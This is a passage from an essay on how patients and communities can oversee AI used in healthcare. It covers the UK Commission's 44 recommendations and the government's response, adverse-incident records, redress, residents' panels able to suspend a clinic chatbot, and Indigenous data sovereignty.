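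The Commission recommended that the public be able to search for safety information about specific AI-enabled devices, including adverse incidents. The MHRA compares this to its Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects reported for each medicine. The record should also show how much each product is used, because a device with 50 reports from 10 million uses has a much lower rate (5 per million) than one with 5 reports from 10,000 uses (500 per million).

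The record would also need to identify the software version, because an update can fix an old fault or introduce a new one. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, lists version control among the Commission's main recommendations.

A record of medical devices would leave out much of the generative AI that patients encounter, including scribes that only summarise consultations. Robinson reports that the NHS in the Midlands has agreed to buy scribes from the company Heidi for 1,239 GP practices and more than 70,000 clinicians in other services. Patients there might be able to look up a scribe's faults only if it does more than summarise.

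### Redress

A patient harmed by a system may want an explanation, an apology, further treatment or money. A taskforce chaired by a senior judge has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so she can't claim against the software and has to find a person or organisation that was at fault.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has issued guidance on how the existing indemnity scheme and negligence rules apply when clinicians use AI, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Hospitals can learn from it who will cover a claim. But Mondaq also reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents across all groups in the call for evidence thought the legal framework on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps.

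The invented clinic could make claims easier without waiting for a new law. It could promise to give any patient who complains, within two weeks, a copy of her conversation, the version of the chatbot and the name of whoever reviewed the answer. It could also publish a short account of each upheld complaint and what the clinic changed as a result. Without these published accounts, ten patients could each receive a private settlement for the same fault while the fault remained in the chatbot.

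### The right to refuse or withdraw

Eastern Eye reports that the Commission's proposals would let the MHRA remove approval from products that stop working effectively. Residents who object to a product that works as intended have no equivalent power. When a region buys an AI scribe for more than a thousand practices, patients at one practice can complain, opt out if the practice allows it, or find another doctor.

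A clinic's rules could let its residents' panel suspend the chatbot for stated reasons, such as an unannounced update or more missed emergencies than the clinic and the panel had agreed to accept. The contract with the supplier would have to allow suspension without a penalty.

The clinic would also need something to replace the chatbot. If nurses took over all 1,000 weekly conversations at six minutes each, they would need 100 hours a week, compared with 20 for the 200 conversations the chatbot passes to them now. If the clinic had no way to find the other 80 hours, the panel could hardly ever use its power.

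### Did consultation change UK policy?

Communities can use the UK Commission's work to test whether consulting the public has any effect, because the public's demands, the recommendations of 10 September 2026 and the government's reply are all on record. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, published on 6 October 2026.

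| What the public asked for | What the Commission recommended | What the government has promised | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know when AI is used in their care | A "proportionate, system-level approach to transparency" | To make transparency one of ten priorities and prepare guidance on it | Softened |
| Continuous monitoring | Monitoring throughout a device's working life, in proportion to its risks and benefits | To start testing methods now, with draft guidance on product changes by December 2026 | Adopted in principle, for medical devices |
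| Clear accountability | Responsibilities written into contracts, access to redress and fines for manufacturers | A working group on who is responsible for what | Adopted in principle, with the details postponed |

The demand to know was weakened the most. The MHRA describes the outcome as a new "expectation to be informed", which is weaker than a right, because a patient who isn't told may have nothing to enforce. A hospital might meet a "system-level" standard with a poster or a web page. This approach is defensible, since patients would soon stop reading notices if every booking system and scan reader came with one. But hospitals could avoid that problem by giving individual notice only for the uses people mind most, such as triage.

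Of the recommendations the government accepted, those on monitoring fared best. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA will immediately use the third phase of AI Airlock, its testing programme, to work out how to monitor devices after hospitals start using them. The draft guidance due in December covers plans in which a manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make to a device, and within what limits.

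The Commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", meaning that they take the blame for a system they don't control. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, welcomed this recognition, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Relieving doctors of that blame helps patients only if someone else is then accountable to them. The government has left the working group to settle who that should be.

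None of this has changed the law yet. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says that a detailed plan is due by spring 2027, with annual progress reports after that. A preliminary version should appear by the end of 2026, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report.

A Programme Board will meet every quarter to oversee the work. Burges Salmon lists the board's members as representatives of regulators, health bodies, research organisations and the devolved administrations, and doesn't mention patients. If the list is complete, the public has no representative on the board that will set priorities, even though the government asked the public what it wanted.

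Some of what the public said had little visible effect. About a third of the patients and members of the public who answered the call for evidence wanted to start the rules again, but the Commission chose to review and update the existing regulations, which is closer to what most industry respondents wanted. Patients and industry were furthest apart on data governance and privacy, and none of the government's ten priorities has either in its title. (Data protection has its own regulator in the UK, which may be part of the reason.)

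#### Who was heard?

Even where the public got what it asked for, its requests may not have been the cause. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, also lobbied the Commission. Its *Safe, Fast and Trusted* says that six of the Commission's ten key findings matched positions techUK had put forward, and that this agreement carried through to the recommendations. When the findings came out in June, techUK described industry's priorities as "well represented" in the evidence.

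A trade association has a reason to tell its members that it was influential. Most respondents from both industry and the public wanted better monitoring, so the Commission could have recommended it while listening to only one group. Notice is a more informative test because patients cared more than companies about transparency, and that demand produced the weakest result. The consultation seems to have influenced which subjects the Commission covered more than how binding the results were.

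### Authority instead of advice

Indigenous peoples have developed a model in which the community decides. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of an Indigenous people to govern data about its members, lands and culture. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out what this requires:

- *Collective benefit*: the people as a whole should gain from the use of its data, as well as the researchers or companies involved.
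- *Authority to control*: the people decides who may use the data and on what terms.
- *Responsibility*: those who use the data have to show how they are supporting the people, including its ability to manage data itself.
- *Ethics*: the people's own values and wellbeing guide decisions at every stage, including what counts as harm.

Under CARE, the community has authority to control the data, so a hospital can't use it until the community agrees. If the hospital only had to consult the community, it could go ahead after hearing an objection.

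The best-known Māori example of a community controlling its data is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for the Māori language. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days, largely because speakers trusted it to look after the recordings. It kept control of them and licenses their use on terms based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A company that wanted the recordings for an ambient medical scribe would have to accept those terms.

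Māori authority over AI in hospitals is less developed. Waitematā, a public health district in Auckland, includes Māori members in the group that reviews its AI proposals. They can raise problems before a tool reaches patients, but the group belongs to the health service, which still makes the decision.

Under the full model, a health service that wanted to train a scribe on Māori patients' consultations would first seek permission from a body that those patients' communities recognise. That body might allow the recordings to be used only for the scribe, require separate error rates for Māori speakers and end the licence if the company broke the terms. The licence would need to cover the trained model as well as the recordings, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Control over new data also gives communities little power over general LLMs,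 which developers have already trained on public text.

Peoples such as Māori have institutions that can hold this authority, though these institutions don't always agree. The patients of an ordinary clinic would have to create such an institution.

### Local ownership in poorer countries

Pearce and Silva argue that people in low- and middle-income countries may have little say in how AI is adopted, even when decisions made with its help affect their access to care. They argue that fairness should include influence over the tools as well as access to them, and they warn against exporting ways of governing AI that don't fit local priorities or capacity.

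Local ownership also has practical advantages. A country that owns neither the model nor the records may suddenly lose the service if a foreign supplier raises its prices or its funder loses interest. Local owners can correct a fault without waiting for a company whose main customers live elsewhere. Kenya's PROMPTS service shows that part of this is possible, since a Kenyan organisation adapted a model to the country's guidelines and mothers' own words.

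But domestic ownership doesn't give patients control. A health ministry or a company in Nairobi could ignore mothers in a distant county as easily as a foreign company could. Domestic ownership also costs money that a poor health system may need more urgently for nurses. A country that can't afford to build and run its own model could at least insist on keeping its patients' records, testing updates before they go live and getting enough notice to replace the service if the supplier leaves.

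### Objections to community control

The most damaging criticism of consultation is that it lends legitimacy to decisions already made. The UK government had committed the NHS to widespread AI before the Commission asked anyone about the rules, and NHS regions were buying scribes while the Commission worked. An organisation can answer this criticism by publishing beforehand which decisions are still open, and afterwards what it changed and what it refused to change. If nothing is open, it should announce its decision instead of consulting. Setting deadlines also helps. The Irish jury asked for a national strategy on AI in health care by the first quarter of 2026, so anyone could check whether the government had met the deadline.

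Critics also point out that volunteers often aren't typical. A retired engineer, for example, is more likely to join a hospital panel than a cleaner with two jobs. Choosing members by lottery and paying them for their time reduces the problem, but people can still decline. Even so, the panel should be compared with whoever would decide in its place, and a committee of doctors and managers is usually even less like the patients it serves.

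Giving residents real power also risks letting a majority choose what suits it at a minority's expense. Residents could vote for a cheap voice-only chatbot that deaf patients can't use. Some protections should therefore be outside the vote, such as a minimum standard of service for each group. Permanent bodies that represent a minority can help to set that standard. In 2026, Belgium's National High Council for Persons with Disabilities published a report on medical AI that called for central systems to validate it and for the doctor-patient relationship to stay "human-to-human", according to The Brussels Times' *Using AI in healthcare exposes patients to risks, report warns*. A council like this can warn a health service about problems that a general panel would miss, but the service can still ignore its advice. A veto would give the council more power, but if every group could veto every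 feature, the clinic might never be able to change anything.

Participation takes time and money. Paying 12 residents £20 an hour for four three-hour meetings a year costs £2,880. Even with staff time added, the total is small compared with the cost of running a chatbot. Delay can matter much more than the expense. In the clinic's example, the cautious setting finds three more emergencies per 1,000 conversations than the other setting. If the clinic handles 1,000 conversations a week and consults for 12 weeks before switching to the cautious setting, it will miss 36 emergencies that it could have caught. It could avoid this by switching provisionally at once and letting the panel confirm or reverse the change later. This approach would work poorly for changes that are hard to undo, such as sending patients' records to a supplier.

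Finally, experts know things that residents don't. Few residents can judge whether a test set was large enough, and nobody should settle the right dose of a blood thinner by a vote. But experts can estimate each chatbot setting's errors and let residents choose between the settings. This doesn't fully separate their roles, because experts also decide which outcomes to count. If they count only missed emergencies and needless trips, residents may never learn that the cautious setting sends people to hospital after the last bus home has left, a problem that a resident who has made that journey would know to ask about.
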